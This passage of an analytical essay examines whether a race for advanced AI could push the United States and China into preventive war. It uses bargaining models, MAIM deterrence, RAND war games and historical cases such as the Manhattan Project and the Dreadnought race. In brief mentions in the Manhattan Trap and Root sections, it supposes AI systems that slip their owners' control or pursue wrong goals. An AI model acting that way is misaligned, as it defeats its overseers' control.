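Even then, China would have nuclear weapons, which Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects to deter an invasion even by a rival with far better AI. China would therefore remain a major power in Monteiro's sense and could keep trying to catch up. The countries most exposed to a dominant AI power would be those with neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by building up some of their own chips, data centres or talent. This is a mild form of balancing. He adds that these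 countries may never catch up if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly.

A lead in AI also doesn't necessarily improve a country's chance of winning a war. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a response to Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks, argues that a country needs enough "good enough" technology, even if it isn't the best in the world, and questions whether the American technological lead would be decisive in a war with China. If so, a ten-month lead in AI models might hardly change what either government could demand from the other.

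If AI suddenly raised one state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 per cent while it and its rival still shared the benefits equally, the risk of war would jump from zero to 21 per cent in Powell's worked case. The danger would come from the leader, which would be dissatisfied with its share and demand more. The laggard could reduce the danger by conceding some benefits or quickly regaining its strength.

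AI might also let a laggard catch up much faster than Organski imagined. A country can't copy another's factories overnight, but anyone who steals an AI model's files has the whole model, though they still need chips to run it. The laggard could reach parity in months, which would leave little time to renegotiate who gets what. In Powell's model, parity would make war less likely if the benefits were still shared equally, but more likely if the leader had already taken most of them.

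Powell's model holds the balance of power constant, even after the states reach an agreement. This fits AI poorly because some of the things the states would bargain over are themselves sources of power. If a leader sold advanced chips to a dissatisfied laggard, the laggard could use them to build stronger AI and then demand more. A share of the profits from AI, or access to medicines developed with it, might satisfy the laggard with less effect on the balance.

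Uncertainty may be worse in AI than it was for armies, because rivals can't easily see what is inside a laboratory. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals can do, so she suggests a faster and more open race could be safer. This fits Reed's explanation of why parity is dangerous, though that explanation supports openness more clearly than speed. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the problem because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

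International relations theorists usually treat a state as a single actor that controls its own power, but in AI much of that power belongs to companies. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. An American company might build a data centre only to serve its customers, but China could still see it as a military threat. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Commercial competition could therefore provoke the balancing that Waltz expected, even if the US government did not seek dominance.

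Private ownership also makes it less clear who would act as Kindleberger's hegemon. A dominant AI company could pay for safety research that everyone uses, and Segal notes that the largest firms could set safety standards before governments do. But a company can't tax its rivals to cover the cost or punish them for ignoring the standards. A dominant government could do both at home, and could pressure other countries by withholding chips or market access. It might not use that power to make AI safer, however. In Kindleberger's account, the United States was strong enough to stabilise the world economy in the 1930s but chose not to.

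## Would rivals attack to stop a state from becoming dominant?

Organski thought a weaker state would be foolish to fight before it had caught up with its rival. This makes sense for a state that is gaining ground. But a state that is falling further behind may never have a better chance of winning than it has today, so it may have a reason to attack even though it is weaker.

In Powell's earlier model, states that know each other's strength and costs settle their disputes by bargaining. According to the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, private information (such as a state's true strength) or commitment problems can prevent such a bargain.

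Fearon analysed both in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that a commitment problem can cause war even between states that know everything about each other, if power shifts far and fast enough.

### Why the laggard might not wait

Suppose two states, Alder and Birch, share a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war would take the whole prize from then on, and fighting would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.5. Birch, which is behind in AI, has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now. After the first period, Alder's new AI will reduce that chance to 10 per cent.

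If Birch attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. Alder can offer it the whole prize for the first period, which is worth 1, but Alder's promises about the other nine periods are harder to believe. Once Alder is stronger, it could fight for the remaining 9 and expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.5 = 7.6, so it would rather fight than let Birch have more than 9 − 7.6 = 1.4. Birch can therefore count on at most 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 from peace, so it attacks because it expects 4.5 from war.

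An even split would give each state 5, while war would give each 4.5. Alder would agree to the split today, but Birch can't trust Alder to keep sharing equally once Alder has the new AI.

Different assumptions can make peace possible:

| What happens to Birch's 50 per cent chance of winning | Value to Birch of attacking now | Best peace Birch can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 10 per cent after one period | 4.5 | 2.4 |
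| Falls to 40 per cent after one period | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Falls by 10 points a period until it reaches 10 per cent | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Falls to 10 per cent after one period, but attacking costs Birch 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In the second row, Birch stays strong enough that Alder would later concede up to 4.1 rather than fight. Birch would attack if its strength were instead going to fall below one third. In the third row, Birch ends up as weak as in the first, but the shift is slow enough for Alder to compensate it. Alder can give Birch the whole prize for the three periods in which Alder is still growing stronger, and another 1.9 over the remaining seven.

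The last row shows how nuclear retaliation might make attacking so damaging to Birch that it accepts a poor peace. Birch's own nuclear weapons could also improve that peace, because they would make a later war more damaging to Alder. If Alder would also lose 3 from that war, it would concede up to 3.9 to avoid it, and peace would be worth 4.9 to Birch.

These figures assume that Alder later gives Birch as much as it can before Alder itself would rather fight. If Alder gave Birch only what Birch could gain by fighting, a fall to 40 per cent would leave Birch with 1 + 3.1 = 4.1, and Birch would attack. So a small or gradual shift in power makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

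### Why the leader might attack

A leader whose rival is catching up has the same problem. Suppose Alder has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 50 per cent chance next period. Attacking now gives it an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5. The best peace it can count on is worth only 6, because Birch will concede no more than 5 once Birch is stronger. Waiting would be as good as attacking only if Alder's losses from fighting were at least 3 instead of 0.5.

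*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, examines three scenarios for how the development of AGI might lead to preventive war. The two researchers consider war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same conclusion.

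One possible explanation is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might already have weapons based on it. A lagging state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on a forecast and attack with weaker forces. If Burdette and Demelash are right, force would remain a danger after one state became dominant, because that state would have an advantage to protect. But their conclusion is a judgement about situations that have never occurred, so nobody can check it against past cases.

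Burdette and Demelash trace the pressure for a preventive attack to four variables, which Import AI, a newsletter, quotes from their paper:

- the shift in power that a state expects;
- how well different kinds of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

They think attacks are more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and even more likely if leaders also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to keep its advantage for a long time. In the example of Alder and Birch, a leader with these beliefs would expect their state's chance of winning to fall suddenly and sharply, and not recover.

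Jack Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that explaining to officials how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which often briefs governments on how powerful AI might become.

### How much a nuclear-armed laggard would lose

Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests that these beliefs would be mistaken, at least about a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent as many people as China and 7 per cent as many as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

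Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can usually win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. AI might therefore make the United States much richer and better armed than China without enabling it to dictate terms on anything China considered vital.

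If so, China's bargaining position would fall much less than Birch's does in the first row of the table, and China would have less reason to attack. The argument is weaker for disputes over territory that matters less to one of the states. Fearon allows that better targeting might help a state seize such territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example of how AI could be used. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them.

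A state that lagged in AI and feared for its nuclear weapons could also build different ones instead of attacking. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, and Fearon thinks worries about American missile defence contributed to its development. A dominant AI power might provoke more responses like this. Its rivals would then be racing in weapons even if they never attacked and had given up trying to match its AI.

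Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike merely because AI has improved its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. An attack in such a crisis would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, but a shift in power could make it more likely by leaving one side unsure whether its weapons would survive a first strike.

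*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also concludes that conflict over the development of AGI should be unlikely. It argues that better and faster decisions would change war less than people expect, partly because adversaries quickly learn to be unpredictable. For example, an AI can't predict which of two routes an opponent will take if the opponent chooses by tossing a coin.

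### What leaders might believe

Even if Fearon is right, the leaders of a state that is behind might disagree with him and act accordingly. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of desperation.

Mueller also gives reasons why Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put the technology to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company, and so see it as less of a military threat.

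*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr's essay for a RAND project, similarly reports that most accounts describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. American officials and AI leaders, meanwhile, assume that they are ahead and can stay there. To Mazarr, neither side seems to be preparing for a sudden strategic defeat, although he accepts that this could change if a single clear threshold became apparent.

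*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND role-playing exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This gives some support to the link between belief and action that Burdette and Demelash describe, although an aggressive response need not involve force.

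In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams typically represent governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying an AI that would transform the world. The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time.

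These exercises show that people can find a preventive attack reasonable while playing out a scenario, but not how often real governments would agree. Players don't have to live with a nuclear war afterwards, and a game that lasts hours encourages drastic moves that a government would debate for months.

### Attacks on suspicion

In the Alder and Birch example, power shifts without anyone choosing it, and both sides see it coming. In reality, a state decides whether to build a new weapon or a more powerful AI, and it may be able to hide the project. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this situation in *Known Unknowns* (2014).

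Debs and Monteiro found that peace prevails if rivals can clearly see whether a state has decided to start a project that would make it dominant. A state won't start a project that it knows would provoke an attack, so its rivals don't have to carry out the threat. If the project might go unnoticed, however, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret before its rivals can respond. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without proof, even if the state has no such project. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

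Their model is more elaborate, but a simple example illustrates the logic. Suppose Alder suspects that Birch has a secret project that would do Alder 4 units of harm if it succeeded. Attacking would do Alder 1 unit of harm and would certainly stop the project. Attacking is then worthwhile if Alder thinks the project is more than 25 per cent likely to exist. At 30 per cent Alder attacks, even though there is probably nothing to destroy. If attacking did Alder only 0.4 units of harm, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent would be enough. Debs and Monteiro likewise found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are doing nothing.

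*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would probably be too large for a state to conceal. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble judging how fast a rival is approaching AGI. Both could be right, since satellite photos can reveal a data centre but not what its models can do. China could be sure that an American project existed and still not know whether it was three months or ten years from superintelligence.

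### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of attack could deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. In 2025 they introduced the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, for a situation in which no state makes an aggressive bid for such control because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference with the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres.

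Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose this but also think it describes the world today, because they believe AI projects are already easy enough to sabotage for the threat to exist. Their proposal also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous users and staying competitive in AI.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. MAIM is closer to Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, in which the threat of a preventive attack stops a state from starting a visible project.

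*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that, if China expects this, it will act to sabotage the American project. The third is that, if China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

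The conclusion could be doubtful even if each claim is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. Then the chance that the United States backs down is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. There is a 51 per cent chance that China does not act. In the remaining 15 per cent of cases, China acts and the United States refuses to give way, so the policy leads to the conflict it was meant to prevent. Even with different percentages, any doubt that the United States would back down creates some risk of war.

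Mazarr, who criticised MAIM in an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks the United States or China would have to hit hundreds of targets to cripple the other's AI industry, and that neither could do this without nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM could reply that covert interference with one important training run might be enough. Mueller's essay suggests, though, that attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects. A state could credibly threaten minor sabotage, but this would only delay its rival, and the rival might not believe a threat of a massive strike.

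Minor sabotage might then be common even if it deterred nobody. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would take very few resources, so a state might try them even with little chance of success. The threat of retaliation does little to deter attackers who expect to stay hidden. A bid for dominance could therefore lead to persistent sabotage that neither starts a war nor stops the project.

Another problem is that nobody has agreed what a state would have to do to justify an attack on it. Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to start a war over. A state might attack a harmless project on weak evidence, or wait for certainty and strike too late. He and his colleagues feared that "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" would result from each side anxiously studying the other.

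MAIM could also speed up the race it is meant to restrain. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block any later attack. If so, a state that expected sabotage would have reason to hurry through its vulnerable period and hide its progress. Hiding progress would move the two sides towards Debs and Monteiro's dangerous case.

A more pessimistic article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails if the first state to build AGI wins everything, because each state would rather release an unfinished and unsafe AI than let its rival release one first. The article uses "preemption" to mean deploying first, not attacking. A state that is behind and sees no way to stop the leader by force might therefore take more risks with its own AI. This conclusion depends on the prize being as large as the article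 assumes, which Fearon and Mazarr both doubt.

### Whether a bid for dominance defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argues that these assumptions are reasons not to race. They say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments will understand this. But if China's government understands it, it would see an American project as a threat to China's survival and might attack before the project is finished.

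China would know that an attack could lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think it might still use conventional weapons or cyberattacks, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, so China could doubt that it would retaliate with full force. Having less destructive ways to attack might therefore make an attack more likely.

They list three ways a state could race without much risk of being attacked. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the assumption that governments understand its importance. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely. Or the rivals might think they can win the race themselves, which requires a close contest.

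Given that last exception, a larger American lead could, on Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, both slow China's research and make a Chinese attack more likely. While the two sides are close, both have reason to hurry, but each still has a chance of winning and so has less reason to attack. If one side pulls away, its rival may stop hoping to win and consider force instead.

A state that survived this danger would face two others. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power's military would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew very fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. If the state did keep control, whoever commanded the AI would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

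Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose two states, Alder and Birch, each value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between them at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Alder then holds back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Birch will too. If racing alone were worth 5, each state would be better off racing whatever the other did, and the situation would be the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

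Much depends on whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5, that is, less or more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth less because of the dangers of attack, loss of control and tyranny. A leader might agree while its rival is strong enough to attack, but change its mind once it feels safe from attack and confident that it can control its AI. Greater dominance could therefore end a leader's willingness to cooperate.

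If a state gains less from racing alone than from mutual restraint, it still needs confidence that its rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman propose a system for verifying that neither state has a superintelligence project. They think this is feasible because such a project would look different from ordinary commercial AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That is hard to reconcile with current practice at American companies, which use the same laboratories, chips and models to serve paying customers and to pursue superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe expect verification to require intrusive access to economic and military secrets.

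*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of game-theoretic models to study the same race. The last model adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These dangers could create conditions for the two sides to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI. Like the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*, they give a state less reason to want to win alone.

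Fearon would reject the premise of a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman take from supporters of the race. But governments that wrongly believed in such an advantage might still behave as Katzke and Futerman argue.

### Making an attack unnecessary

Mueller groups the ways a state can prevent attacks on its AI projects into three strategies: protecting the projects so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals so that they see less need to attack. Protection can mean hiding facilities, spreading them out or keeping spares. It is expensive and may slow the state's own AI development, and an attacker can still look for whatever remains exposed.

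Retaliation seems cheaper for the United States because it already has a military built to deter China. Retaliation works best against large attacks that everyone can trace. A government that announces exactly what would trigger retaliation makes its threat more believable, but also tells its rivals how far they can safely go.

A leading state might reassure rivals by sharing technology, letting them inspect its projects or deliberately leaving some of its AI infrastructure open to attack. If a rival knows it could still damage the leader's data centres next year, it has less reason to do so this year. But the leader can't leave its data centres vulnerable and also protect them from attack. Sharing technology could also help a rival build better weapons. Mueller warns that rivals will judge a state mainly by its actions, so reassurance from a government that is racing hard may not persuade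 anyone.

Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about Chinese AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and make its society better able to withstand cyberattacks and other harm from AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, as in the third row of the table, where Alder has time to compensate Birch. If AI systems instead began improving themselves very quickly, there would be less time for compensation, and the pressure to break a promise not to attack would be greatest when the promise mattered most.

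In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. This would mean making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI makes possible. Their inspiration is the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that can survive coming second has less reason to race recklessly or attack the leader.

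Neither strategy requires anyone to slow down. Frelinger and Mueller say theirs is not meant to win the race or limit its pace, and Mazarr wants American investment to continue. The strategies could therefore reduce the risk of war without reducing commercial competition or government spending.

Both strategies are advice to the United States, which currently leads. But in the example of Alder and Birch, war becomes less likely when Birch, which is behind, can withstand what Alder builds. If countermeasures kept Birch's chance of winning at 40 per cent instead of 10, Birch could accept peace even though Alder had the better AI. To avoid a preventive attack, a leader might therefore have to let its rival build defences against the advantage the leader is racing to gain.

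## What happened when one state led in an earlier weapons technology?

No state has yet gained the military advantage from AI that these arguments assume, so the closest evidence comes from earlier weapons. The United States was ahead of Germany in building an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and from 1945 to 1949 it was the only country that had one. Britain had the world's strongest navy in 1906, when it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed all existing ones, including Britain's own. Historians know roughly how large the lead was in each case, what the leader and its rival did, and whether anyone considered using force.

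### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began largely out of fear of Germany. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, describes how Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists warned Americans that German scientists might get the bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists knew as much as the Americans did. German officials decided that year that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one either.

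The American lead can't have discouraged the Germans, because they didn't know about it. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how ten captured German physicists, who had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, were astounded by the news of Hiroshima.

Allied officials realised only gradually that they had no competitor. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the advancing Allied armies to search for German atomic research, found documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according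 to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time, however, he wanted further confirmation.

The United States did not try to slow down, and it tested its first bomb eight months later. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory once the German threat had gone. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had worked on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one.

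Groves's doubts can explain part of this, but only until Germany surrendered in May 1945. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* gives an example with the same problem. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but he and his colleagues worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that speed took priority over safety partly because of uncertainty about German progress. That may explain decisions in 1942, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test in July 1945.

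The United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders wanted to end that war quickly. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) summarises Wellerstein's argument that the atomic bomb project was "essentially self-sustaining" when Harry Truman became president in April 1945. Truman left nearly every decision to his subordinates, who never seriously debated whether to use the bomb. Stopping was also politically risky. James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, had warned President Roosevelt in March that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it produced nothing.

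Some Americans were also thinking about the Soviet Union as the next rival. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Just after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and removed a large stock of radium. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how many of the project's scientists began to fear what would happen after the war. Kuznick notes that leading scientists warned that a surprise attack on Japan could start an uncontrollable arms race with the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the Manhattan Project* reports a private poll in which 46 per cent of the project's scientists in Chicago favoured a demonstration explosion off the Japanese coast. The dispute was about how to use the bomb, and hardly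 anyone proposed building it more slowly.

This counts against the idea that a leader will relax once its rival drops out. But the United States was fighting a world war, and a leader at peace might have behaved differently.

### The American monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the United States. According to the historian Houghton, American intelligence officers, scientists, soldiers and politicians had generally agreed that a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953.

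The American nuclear monopoly did not discourage the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the Soviet atomic project as small until August 1945. Stalin thought the bombing of Hiroshima was meant to deprive him of gains in the Far East and give the United States the upper hand in the postwar settlement. Two weeks after the bombing, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. It was an enormous undertaking for a country that the war had devastated, and it finished 20 months after the target date the government had set in 1946. Spies helped by passing on the American design.

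Truman expected the atomic monopoly to bring large diplomatic gains and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Stalin became more cautious about starting a war but less willing to compromise, because he feared that any concession would look weak and invite more pressure. The Americans hoped he would be more flexible at a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, but he was stubborn.

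The United States built atomic bombs slowly at first. Declassified figures show that it had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later, 50 in mid-1948 and almost 300 by June 1950. Los Alamos also worked on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but had found no workable design by 1949. The lack of a competitor may partly explain the slow progress, but technical trouble at the reactors that made plutonium also held production back, and many scientists had gone home after the war.

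### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would inspect every country. No great power could veto punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

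The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its lead with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

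The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the talks produced no agreement. Ross counts appointing Baruch and supporting bomb tests among Truman's missteps. The United States exploded two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch presented the plan. A more generous offer might have done better, but Stalin had already been running a crash programme for ten months and may have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans proposed.

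### Why the United States did not attack

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, recounts that Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both suggested using the American nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union while it lasted. According to the paper, the idea of a preventive war never received a serious hearing, mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting a war. The historian Gentile, by contrast, describes the idea as widespread among American planners, although leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a national ideal.

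The United States also might not have won quickly, so morality was probably not the only obstacle. According to Holloway, a military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. That December, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a war plan in which Soviet armies would overrun most of Western Europe and the Allies would have to fight their way back, much as they had in 1944. American leaders also thought they had until 1953 to decide, so the decision seemed less urgent.

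American officials considered preventive war again in NSC 68, a secret review of national security from April 1950. NSC 68 rejected the idea partly because a surprise attack would probably not force the Soviet leaders to surrender, and partly because many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Mateusz treats this as evidence that it would also be unwilling to attack China if China were about to catch up in AI. This evidence is weaker if American leaders held back because they expected a long war, since a government that believed AI would let it win quickly and with few losses might attack.

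### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test ended American restraint in weapons development. Truman announced on 31 January 1950, five months after the test, that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* attributes his decision to domestic politics and the fear that the Soviet Union would get the weapon first. Norris Bradbury, then director of Los Alamos, later told the Los Angeles Times that "there was no easy way to stop it."

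A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. Most of its members wanted the United States to promise never to build one. They argued that the country could risk letting the Soviet Union go first, because the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Truman was not willing to take that risk.

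In the race to build the hydrogen bomb, the American lead shrank to three years, from four with the atomic bomb. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type nine months later and a full one in November 1955.

Even if the United States had held back, the Soviet Union might still have built a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had started work on one before Truman's announcement. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

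The Soviet test shocked American leaders, and so did the Communist victory in China's civil war around the same time. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting of NSC 68, thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. NSC 68 called for a rapid build-up of nuclear and conventional forces, which seemed unrealistic until the Korean War began in June 1950. The US defence budget then tripled by 1953. Without the Korean War, losing the monopoly might have led to a much smaller build-up.

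### HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

In 1906 Britain had more than twice as many battleships as Germany. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's building programme, expected Germany's fleet to remain smaller but wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would avoid fighting it. Even if Britain won, it might lose so many ships that other navies could threaten it.

HMS *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Britain's large stock of older battleships now mattered less, and Germany could compete in the new type without first matching decades of British shipbuilding. Germany still started late, and its first ship of the type entered service in October 1909, almost three years after *Dreadnought*.

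Britain might have lost its advantage in older ships anyway, since the United States and Japan were also planning battleships with more heavy guns. It is also unclear whether Britain built *Dreadnought* with Germany in mind. Nicholas Lambert argues in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999) that Admiral Fisher, who was responsible for the ship, cared at least as much about saving money and the French and Russian navies as about Germany.

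The table shows how many battleships and battlecruisers of the new type the two governments ordered in each budget year. It leaves out three ships that British dominions and colonies paid for.

| Budget year | Britain | Germany | British lead in total ordered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
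| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

The Liberal government that took office in Britain in December 1905 scaled back its predecessors' plan to build four ships a year, partly to save money and partly in the hope that Germany would follow. Instead, Germany passed a law in 1908 that raised its own building rate to four a year.

The British Admiralty then feared that Germany was secretly building even faster and might have 17 or more of the new ships by the spring of 1912. After a public panic, Britain ordered eight ships in one year. In the spring of 1912, Germany had nine in service. Belfield and Ruhl (2022) warn in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* that mistaken fears have repeatedly led the United States to rush military technologies it may not have needed. Britain seems to have made a similar mistake in 1909, although Germany really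 was building more ships than before.

In 1912 Germany halved its orders to two ships a year, as its 1908 law had scheduled, so the cut is not evidence that the trailing state was giving up. A new law that year added three ships over the following years, though Tirpitz had wanted more. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more of the new ships than Germany and would build two for every extra one Germany added. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German ones.

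British shipbuilding had made the race look unwinnable to Germany, which also needed the money for its army. The new ships were expensive, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal to let them through. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan, and German leaders gave priority to their own army again, enlarging it in 1912 and 1913. Britain kept ordering four or five ships a year. When war broke out in August 1914, it had 29 of the new ships in service and Germany had 17.

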